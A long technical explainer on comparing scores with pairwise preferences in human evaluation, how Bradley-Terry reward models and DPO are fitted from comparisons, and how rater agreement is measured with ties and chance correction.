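In the Mechanical Turk experiments, different people did the scoring and the comparing. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* had the same people do both, producing a dataset called PPAINT. Five specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 50 flower-and-bird paintings, another five judged 50 landscapes, and another five judged 50 figure paintings. They judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality separately.

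Each expert scored every painting in the genre from 1 to 5 on each dimension, which produced 3,750 scores. After two days' rest, each expert compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed, which produced 45,900 judgements.

To help them score, the experts could look before and during scoring at reference paintings that illustrated each level of the scale. But they always scored first, so they already knew the paintings they were comparing, and this may have improved their comparisons.

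The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. $W$ averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, equivalent to average correlations between two experts' rankings of 0.74 and 0.62. Comparisons had the higher $W$ in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and dimension, and their advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

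One objection is that an expert's ranking on one dimension used 612 judgements when it came from comparisons but only 50 when it came from scores. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons, so random mistakes had far more chance to cancel out.

To control for this, the researchers converted each expert's scores into verdicts on the same 612 pairs and measured agreement pair by pair, without building rankings. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted scores. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly and on 28.7% when their scores were converted. Direct comparisons had the higher kappa in 12 of the 15 combinations.

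So the advantage doesn't come only from the number of judgements. Part of it may come from the many ties that a five-point scale produces. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain on a scale from 0 to 100.

The experts also spent far longer comparing than scoring, about 108 hours against 7, or roughly seven hours per expert against half an hour. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. One expert's scores correlated at 0.791 with the full panel's scores, and three experts' scores correlated at 0.910.

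Three scorers together needed about an hour and a half, a fifth of the time one expert spent comparing. Their higher correlation with the full panel is partly automatic, because three of the five experts make up more of that panel than one does. Still, these results are a reason for a project with a fixed budget and plenty of qualified raters to consider more scorers before paying for hundreds of comparisons.

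### Using scores to restore the scale

PPAINT's comparisons rank the paintings within each genre, but they don't show whether the best landscape is better than the best figure painting, or whether either is good. The researchers used the scores to put the genres on a common scale. For each genre and dimension, they looked for six paintings to use as anchors, two each at levels 2, 3 and 4, choosing those whose scores the experts agreed on most closely. They found between three and six each time.

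They then estimated quality with Elo, a rating method from chess that raises the winner's rating after each comparison and lowers the loser's. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved every anchor's rating $q_i$ part of the way towards a target $\bar q_i$ based on its average score:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + 0.15\,(\bar q_i - q_i).$$

Finally, an S-shaped function converted the ratings into scores between 1 and 5:

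$$\hat s_i = 1 + \frac{4}{1+e^{-(a q_i+b)}}.$$

The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ to the anchors from all genres and dimensions together. The comparisons determined most of the order, while a few scores with high agreement set the scale.

As a check, they repeated the process with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two methods' final scores differed by 0.157 points on average. Without anchors, the difference was 0.282 points, but the two methods still ranked the paintings almost identically, so the anchors mainly set the scale. Both methods used the same anchors, so their agreement doesn't show that the scale is right. If all five experts in a genre were too generous, the anchors would make the final scores too high.

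### When scores and comparisons disagree

PPAINT measured how well experts agreed with each other within each format. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured how often the two formats produced different winners. They collected scores and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers scored single responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared pairs, with ties allowed. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three.

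| Verdicts from scores and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The formats gave the same verdict on only 40.6% of pairs, which Bansal and colleagues report as inconsistency in about 60% of the data. In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both formats produced a winner, they chose different ones about a third of the time.

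Different people did the scoring and the comparing, and people disagree even when they use the same format. The researchers checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the scores and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%).

So switching format produced about as much disagreement as switching workers. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because combining three workers' answers in each format should have raised agreement between the formats. But they give little reason to think most of the 60% comes from the format.

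Some disagreement between comparisons and scores may arise because the format leads people to weigh different qualities. When Bansal and colleagues asked workers to explain their judgements, they found a pair in which the workers comparing responses preferred a dense one and called the other dull. The workers scoring responses marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. One example from two groups of people can't establish that the format caused the difference, though. Pairs with conflicting verdicts also tended to have closer scores, so they were probably harder to judge in either format.

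In another test, raters scored both responses in a pair while looking at them together. The verdicts from these scores differed from those based on separate scores in 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing the alternative may change the scores people give, but ordinary inconsistency could also explain the result, since there was no second round of separate scoring for comparison.

The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 Alpaca responses. People judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses, a randomly chosen Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. The score-trained reward model raised this to 39.2%, and the comparison-trained one raised it to 45.1%. When people scored responses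 instead, the score-trained model raised the win rate by 5 percentage points and the comparison-trained one by 4.3.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of evaluating favours models trained on the same kind of data. The evidence that scoring does so is weak, because the two models differed by a negligible 0.7 points when scored. Comparisons showed an advantage for the model trained on comparison data that scoring did not detect. Part of that advantage may have come from a larger budget, since the comparison data cost $600 to collect and the score data $150.

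### Machine translation has switched back and forth

WMT, the annual translation conference, has used both formats at scale. In its first evaluation, in 2006, raters used five-point scales to score each translation's fluency and how well it kept the meaning. Ranking several translations of a sentence soon became the main method, but raters often disagreed, so ranking didn't guarantee reliable judgements. In 2016 the organisers tried direct assessment, in which a rater scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. It ordered the systems much as ranking did, and they adopted it as the official method the following year. With scores, a system's result no longer depended on which competitors appeared beside it.

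Side-by-side evaluation has since returned. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgement* (2025), Song and colleagues found that annotators agreed more when they saw two translations together than when they marked errors in one at a time. This held even when they marked errors in both translations, so seeing the alternative seems to help whether or not annotators have to pick a winner. But all the formats gave stable rankings of the translation systems, so more consistent individual judgements may matter little once a study averages over enough of them.

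### The cost of comparing

Scoring $d$ items once takes $d$ judgements, while comparing every pair takes $d(d-1)/2$. Two responses to a prompt need two scores or only one comparison. But PPAINT's 50 paintings per genre need 50 scores or 1,225 comparisons, and 1,000 essays need 1,000 scores or 499,500 comparisons.

Raters don't have to compare every pair, because comparisons also connect items indirectly. If A and B have both been compared with C, those results give some evidence of how A would do against B. Connecting all $d$ items takes at least $d-1$ comparisons. If the items fall into two groups with no comparison between them, we can't tell from the data how the groups relate.

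The arrangement of the comparisons matters as well as their number. Shah and colleagues worked out how the total squared error grows for several designs when the number of judgements, $n$, is large. Comparing every pair equally often gives an error proportional to $d^2/n$, which is the best possible rate. Two much sparser designs achieve the same rate:

- In a star, every item meets one common reference item.
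- In an expander, each item meets only a few others, but the pairs are spread so that no large group is poorly connected to the rest.

In a chain, where each item is compared only with its two neighbours, the error is at least proportional to $d^3/n$. Mistakes accumulate along the chain, so the data give little information about how the first item compares with the last. The error is similarly large when a single pair joins two large groups, because the estimated difference between the groups depends entirely on that pair. In experiments with 140 Mechanical Turk workers per task, comparing all pairs gave the lowest error and the chain the highest, as the theory predicts.

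The star design has a practical weakness that these rates don't reflect. If the reference item is far worse than the others, they will all beat it nearly every time, so the results will barely show which of them are better.

PPAINT used half of the possible pairs, chosen so that any two paintings were either compared directly or both compared with some third painting. To check whether half was enough, the researchers had a vision-language model (one that interprets images as well as text) judge all 1,225 pairs. Rankings from half of its judgements correlated 0.986 with rankings from all of them, and the correlation had levelled off well before half the pairs were used. Fewer comparisons might have been enough for the experts too, although the model's mistakes may differ from theirs.

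For a larger collection of 3,000 paintings, the researchers had the model compare every pair among 50 paintings and then compare each remaining painting with ten of those 50. This took 30,725 model calls instead of the roughly 4.5 million needed for all possible pairs.

In comparative judgement, a method for assessing pupils' work, teachers pick the better of two pieces, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. Verhavert and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 of these assessments and estimated that each piece needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Since every comparison involves two pieces, 100 essays would need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70. That is far fewer than the 4,950 possible pairs, but five to seven times as many judgements as scoring each essay once.

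Adaptive comparative judgement tries to reduce the number further by pairing essays that seem close in quality, because the result of a lopsided comparison is predictable. Critics object that this inflates the usual measure of reliability,

$$R = \frac{V - E}{V},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the estimated qualities and $E$ is their average squared standard error. Anything that spreads the estimates out without a matching increase in $E$ makes the assessment look more reliable.

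Suppose the judges toss coins. In the first round, essay A beats B and C beats D. The adaptive procedure then pairs the two winners and the two losers. Whatever the results, one essay ends with two wins, another with none, and no result contradicts the rest. If the judges had tossed a coin for each of the six possible pairs, the results would have contained a contradiction five times out of eight, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In larger assessments, adaptive pairing also keeps early winners apart from early losers, so later rounds seldom correct the effects of chance in the early ones.

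Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed in a 2015 simulation that an adaptive procedure can produce substantial reliability estimates even when the judgements are random. A safer test is to have a second group of judges compare the same work independently and check whether the two scales agree. Random judgements would produce scales that disagree, because chance would favour different work in each group.

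## How a reward model is learned from comparisons

To get rewards from judgements that only identify the better response, developers assume that each response has an unobserved quality and that raters choose according to noisy impressions of it. They then look for the quality values that make the recorded choices most likely.

### From noisy impressions to win probabilities

Thurstone's model treats noise in the same way as the earlier formula for misordered pairs. A rater's impression of a response is its quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and she picks the response that left the better impression. She therefore prefers response 1 with probability

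$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_1-u_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve $\Phi$ with the logistic function, $\operatorname{sigmoid}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(u_1-u_2) = \frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1}+e^{u_2}}.$$

The odds of winning are then $e^{u_1-u_2}$, so each extra unit of quality multiplies them by about 2.7. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that this formula holds if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives a weaker condition, which is that the difference between the two impressions follows a logistic distribution centred on the difference in quality.

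The choice of curve makes little difference for most pairs. With suitably matched units, the two curves' predictions never differ by more than about one percentage point. In relative terms, they differ most on upsets in very one-sided pairs. Where the Bradley-Terry model predicts one upset in 1,000 comparisons, the matching Thurstone model predicts one in about 40,000.

A win probability of 70% can mean that every rater chooses inconsistently, or that 70% of raters always prefer response 1 and the rest never do. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that raters are consistent but have different biases, so the only randomness is in who judges the pair. They note that randomness in the comparison itself can produce the same formula. A gap in latent quality therefore doesn't show whether a difference is hard to see or whether people disagree about it.

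### The loss

A reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs this way from a model that could already summarise Reddit posts. Write $r(x,y)$ for the output given prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the chosen and rejected responses. The Bradley-Terry probability of the choice that the rater actually made is $\operatorname{sigmoid}(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$. Training should make the product of these probabilities over all pairs as large as possible, which is the same as making the sum of their negative logarithms as small as possible. The loss for one pair is therefore

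$$L = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry training as the most common way to fit a reward model.

| Reward of chosen response | Reward of rejected response | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

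Adding 5 to both rewards, so that 2 and 1 become 7 and 6, does not change the probability or the loss.

Each training step raises the chosen response's reward and lowers the rejected one's. The size of the gradient on each reward equals the probability that the model gave to the rejected response being preferred. This is 0.27 when the chosen response has a reward of 2 and the rejected one has a reward of 1, but only 0.007 when the rewards are 6 and 1. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores closely. The two gradients are equal and opposite, so the loss doesn't determine the average of the two rewards.

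Each judgement is ordinal, but the fitted rewards are cardinal because the size of the gap between two rewards depends on how often raters disagree. If 73 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B, the total loss is lowest when A's reward is 1 point higher than B's. If 90 prefer A, the best gap is 2.2 points, and if they split evenly, it is zero.

Reward-model datasets, however, seldom contain 100 judgements of the same pair. Each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ judgements. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had been compared more than 1.7 million times. Estimating a separate quality for each response takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, far more than $N/2$, so the network instead predicts quality from features of the text. If raters prefer the clearer explanation in 73% of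 many similar pairs, the network can learn a gap of about 1 for that difference in clarity, even though nobody judged any of those pairs twice. Sun and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, the predictions of a suitable network trained this way approach the true rewards, apart from an additive constant. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that quality varies smoothly with the features.

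### Comparing video clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which showed better behaviour. They could also call the clips equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the pair was dropped. A typical answer took three to five seconds. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well on most tasks as robots trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, given in under an hour, one robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no reward function.

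The researchers chose comparisons because, in their experience, people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. This observation did not come from an experiment.

The reward network assigned a reward to each moment, and a clip's total $R$ was the sum over its moments. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to

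$$0.9\,\operatorname{sigmoid}(R_1-R_2) + 0.05.$$

In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two clips' rewards grows. But a contractor can press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. If the reward model scores one clip 10 points higher and the contractor picks the other, the plain loss is 10, and training may distort many other rewards to reduce it. Assuming a 10% chance that the contractor chooses at random lowers the loss to about 3.

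The researchers also tested whether comparisons were better training data than scores. For scores, a program gave the reward model the true total reward of each clip, and the model learned to predict these totals by minimising squared error. For comparisons, the program reported only which of two clips had the higher total. On the robot tasks, with 700 labels, learning from comparisons worked much better. On the Atari games, with 5,500 labels, the two methods often gave different results, but neither was consistently better.

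This test used no human judgements, so human inconsistency can't explain why comparisons did better on the robot tasks. Extra information can't explain it either, since anyone who knows two totals can work out which is higher. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the totals varied so much in scale that they were hard to predict by regression. This problem didn't arise in the Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards, so the model mostly had to predict whether a reward was positive or negative. The result is evidence against using squared error on raw totals, but another way of fitting the same numbers might have done better.

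### One free constant for every prompt

Let $c(x)$ be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and add it to every reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).$$

For any two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1)+c(x)-r(x,y_2)-c(x) = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The reward differences between responses to the same prompt don't change. The order of the responses, the predicted probabilities and the loss depend only on these differences, so they don't change either. Therefore, no number of within-prompt comparisons can determine $c(x)$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the same proof and concludes that the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt.

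If the model is correct and there are enough comparisons to connect all the responses to a prompt, the comparisons determine the rewards except for the offset. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so two reward functions that predict the same probability for a pair must give that pair the same reward gap. If they agree on the gap between A and B and on the gap between B and C, they can differ only by a constant added to all three rewards. Multiplying the rewards by a constant changes the predicted win rates, which can be checked against raters' choices.

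A trained network still outputs some overall level of reward for each prompt, but that level comes from its starting weights and how it generalises, not from raters' judgements about that prompt. If two answers to an arithmetic question get rewards of 2 and 1, and two attempts at a difficult proof get −3 and −4, the arithmetic answers are not necessarily better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns for the same reason that a single reward is not a probability of being correct, and that anyone who needs such a probability must fit a further conversion. Because comparisons don't determine the level for each prompt, developers are also limited in how far they can use rewards to choose among prompts when selecting data.

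Comparisons constrained the rewards more tightly in Christiano and colleagues' work, because the two clips in a pair usually started from different situations. If both clips were equally long, adding the same constant to the reward at every moment didn't change the predicted preference, but adding it only in some situations could. They removed this constant by shifting the rewards to a mean of zero, and also rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation.

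Later projects fixed the constant with human-written examples. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's outputs so that the reference summaries in their dataset averaged a reward of 0. The InstructGPT team did the same with the answers its contractors wrote. Both corrections subtract one number from all rewards, so the differences between prompts remain. For example, if the reference summaries of one post average 4 and those of another average −4, the overall mean is already 0 and the correction changes nothing.

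Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward for every response to a prompt $x$ rarely matters for the reinforcement learning itself. The policy can't choose its prompts, so the constant raises its expected reward by the same amount whatever it writes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that reward functions differing only by $c(x)$ also have the same best policy under the penalised objective used in RLHF.

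### Learning from rankings

The InstructGPT team split each of its contractors' rankings into pairs and averaged the loss over them. For $K$ responses to one prompt,

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Dividing the loss by the number of pairs gives each prompt the same weight. Without this division, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

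The team first shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response in a ranking of nine appeared in eight pairs and so contributed to eight separate updates. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together stopped the overfitting and improved predictions on new comparisons. It also saved computation, since the network processed each response only once.

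The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine contain less information than 36 independent judgements. They can't contradict one another, and if a contractor puts one response in the wrong place, several pairs will be wrong together. The Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices instead: the rater picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three responses in the order $y_1, y_2, y_3$, it gives the probability

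$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}\times\frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}.$$

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, this is $0.67 \times 0.73 = 0.49$. Adding $c(x)$ to every reward multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by $e^{c(x)}$, so longer rankings don't determine the offset either.

### Training a policy without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself. This works because the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out in the difference between the two responses' rewards.

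RLHF looks for a policy that earns high rewards without moving far from its starting point, the reference policy. For a given prompt $x$, let $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ be the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to response $y$. RLHF then maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. To find the best policy, define

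$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The policy affects only the divergence, which is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward.

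Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt. It drops out in the subtraction:

$$r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}.$$

DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and minimises the negative log sigmoid of this expression. Zhao points out that the cancellation is the same invariance as before, with $c(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$.

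Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected response 0.04, and the policy in training gives them 0.03 and 0.02. The chosen response has become 1.5 times as likely and the rejected response half as likely. With $\beta=1$, the difference in reward is $\log(1.5/0.5)=1.10$, which implies that raters prefer the chosen response 75% of the time. Real responses have far lower probabilities, but the calculation uses only ratios.

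DPO uses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as its reward. This reward has a definite level for each prompt because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. That level is a convention, like setting the average reward to 0, and provides no evidence about which prompts have better responses.

The same cancellation can cause trouble when the data cover only a few responses per prompt. In the example, probabilities of 0.003 and 0.002 would give the same loss as 0.03 and 0.02. With the lower pair, the policy would have moved the missing probability to responses that nobody compared, some of which may be bad. Lowering both rewards equally is harmless in a separate reward model, but in DPO it changes what the policy writes. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* argues more generally that several policies can minimise the DPO loss, and therefore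 questions whether DPO is equivalent to the RLHF objective.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

A rater could in principle compare responses to two different prompts. The difference in reward would then include $c(x_1)-c(x_2)$, so the comparison would give information about the two offsets. As with single items, connecting $n$ prompts would take at least $n-1$ such comparisons.

Sun and colleagues argue for cross-prompt comparisons on different grounds. The Bradley-Terry loss works for any two prompt-response pairs. Two responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality than two samples from the same model for the same prompt, so the better one is easier to pick. They calculate that a rater who picks the better response 67.5% of the time would be right 72.5% of the time if the variance in quality doubled, and 77.8% if it quadrupled. The variance would double, for example,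 if the average quality of responses varied as much between prompts as the quality of individual responses varies within a prompt.

A larger share of correct labels doesn't guarantee a better reward model, because the easy comparisons may mostly reflect which prompts are easier to answer well. Sun and colleagues therefore tested whether the reward models could choose the best of 500 responses to a single prompt, using six language models, two Anthropic datasets and 40,000 comparisons per run. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons did better, sometimes by a wide margin.

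Cross-prompt comparisons helped more when the responses to each prompt were similar. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses, within-prompt training often produced a nearly useless reward model, and adding cross-prompt comparisons helped a lot. When they paired the best response with the worst, cross-prompt comparisons made little difference. Randomly drawn pairs differed about as little as the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets could benefit from cross-prompt comparisons.

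The researchers simulated all the raters in these experiments by scoring responses with an existing reward model and adding random errors to its choices. The model could score responses to any two prompts on one scale, but if it was trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, the differences between its scores for different prompts were partly arbitrary.

People may also find it confusing to compare responses to different prompts. A rater could consider correctness, effort or usefulness when asked whether a correct one-word answer about the capital of France is better than a proof with one gap. Different raters would probably settle on different criteria, and those differences don't cancel out. Christiano's contractors did compare clips that began in different situations, but they were judging progress on one task that the researchers had described. Ratings of single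 responses could also provide information about the level of each prompt.

### Where the fit breaks

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model: preferences contain no cycles, a single number captures quality, only the difference between rewards matters, and judgements are independent and unaffected by who makes them. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

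Even when all these assumptions hold, the loss has no lowest point for a pair that every rater judged the same way. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a gap of 4 gives 0.018, and a gap of 8 gives 0.0003, so training can always reduce the loss by pushing the rewards further apart. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous. A network flexible enough to fit all the labels would keep increasing the gaps, including for pairs that a second rater might have judged the other way. Christiano's 10% term doesn't prevent this, because the predicted probability still rises with the gap. Developers instead limit the size of the network's weights or stop training early. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights and tuned the penalty using the loss on comparisons held out of training.

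Large reward gaps are also hard to estimate. Raising a predicted win rate from 50% to 50.9% increases the gap by less than 0.04, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases the gap from 4.6 to 6.9. For this reason Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses of fairly similar quality, which is in some tension with their case for cross-prompt comparisons. Close pairs are better for estimating the size of a gap, although labels of which response is better are more reliable for distant pairs.

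In DPO, runaway gaps affect the policy directly. With $\beta = 0.1$, a predicted preference of 99.9% requires the policy to change the odds between the two responses by a factor of about $10^{30}$. If the labels are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty that should keep the policy near its starting point stops working. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, describes replacing pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards as an approximation. Sun and colleagues credit them with identifying this kind of overfitting in DPO.

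Errors in the size of score gaps matter less for best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the responses. Sun and colleagues tried a simpler method that breaks up the pairs and trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response won or lost. It generally chose better responses than Bradley-Terry training and was less affected by wrong labels. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but human raters disagree more often than that. The classifier can't learn whether one prompt's responses are better overall than another's either. Every within-prompt pair has one winner and one loser, so responses to every prompt win half the time on average, however good or bad they are.

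Pooling raters who differ in precision causes a different error. Suppose three responses have qualities 2, 1 and 0. Half the judgements come from careful raters, who prefer the better response with probability $\operatorname{sigmoid}(3\Delta)$ when the quality gap is $\Delta$. The other half come from hasty raters, who prefer it with probability $\operatorname{sigmoid}(0.5\Delta)$. A single Bradley-Terry model, fitted to equal numbers of judgements on each of the three pairs, gives the following results.

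| Quality gap | Careful raters | Hasty raters | Pooled | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 62% | 79% | 75% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 73% | 86% | 90% |

To match the pooled data, the rewards of the three responses would have to differ by 1.31 between neighbours but by only 1.85 between the best and the worst. This is impossible, because the two gaps between neighbours must add up to the gap between the best and the worst. The fitted model has a gap of 1.10 between neighbours. It ranks the responses correctly, but it predicts too weak a preference between neighbours and too strong a preference for the best over the worst, and more data from the same raters wouldn't correct these errors.

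Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose win probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence. This measure weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If developers collected more comparisons between the best and worst responses in the example, the fitted gaps would shrink, even though the responses and raters stayed the same.

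A perfect fit doesn't show that the rewards measure quality, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt are independent of each other. Developers can arrange this by generating every chosen response with a strong model and every rejected one with a weak model. The correct reward is then

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

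where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the strong and the weak model produce the response. This reward measures how typical a response is of the strong model. If the strong model likes bullet points and the weak one doesn't, bullet points earn a higher reward whether or not they help the reader.

When raters want different things, the reward model still fits a single set of rewards to all their judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the fitted model can then act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing some people's interests against others', and that DPO has the same problem. If 60 raters slightly prefer response A and 40 strongly prefer B, A gets the higher reward, because the comparisons don't record how strong each preference is.

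The comparisons may not reveal that the raters form distinct groups. Suppose half of them rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Each response then wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. The same would be true if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, or if every rater chose at random. In all three cases, the reward model gives the responses equal rewards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports the general result that pairwise preferences alone can't identify the mix of preferences among raters, and that identifying it takes rankings of three or more responses. Full rankings would show that B is always in the middle in the first case and A in the second. The InstructGPT team collected rankings but averaged the loss over separate pairs, which discards that information.

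## Measuring agreement and combining it across prompts

A judge's measured agreement with people on pairwise comparisons depends on how researchers count ties and combine results from different prompts, and on how much people agree with each other. Any of these can change the agreement figure by several points even when the judge stays the same.

### Ties and chance

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs and can declare a tie.

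| | Rater 2: first better | Rater 2: tie | Rater 2: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: first better | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Rater 1: tie | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Rater 1: second better | 6 | 6 | 28 |

They give the same verdict on 64 pairs, so their raw agreement is 64%. If we drop the 32 pairs that at least one of them called a tie, they agree on 56 of the remaining 68, or 82%. A third option is to give half a point for each of the 24 pairs that only one rater called a tie, which adds 12 points and makes the agreement 76%. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) used the half-point rule on 119 comparisons of chatbot answers and reported 72% agreement. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about eight points either way.

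Some stricter benchmarks, such as *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), count a scoring model as correct only if it gives the preferred response a higher score, so a tie is an error. This hardly matters for a reward model that outputs long decimals, which rarely tie, but it matters for a judge that uses whole numbers. Suppose a person ranks four responses from best to worst and a judge scores them 9, 7, 7 and 7. The judge orders three pairs correctly and ties the other three. Its agreement is 50% if ties are errors, 75% if they earn half a point, and 100% if we drop them.

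The percentages also have different baselines. Each rater in the table chose the first response 40 times, the second 40 times and a tie 20 times. Two people answering at random with those frequencies would give the same verdict on $0.4^2+0.2^2+0.4^2=36\%$ of pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds this expected agreement $p_e$, as a share of the largest possible excess:

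$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.64-0.36}{1-0.36}=0.44.$$

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that we would expect if we pooled all 200 verdicts and paired them at random:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}=1-\frac{0.36}{0.643}=0.44.$$

The two nearly coincide here, but alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing judgements.

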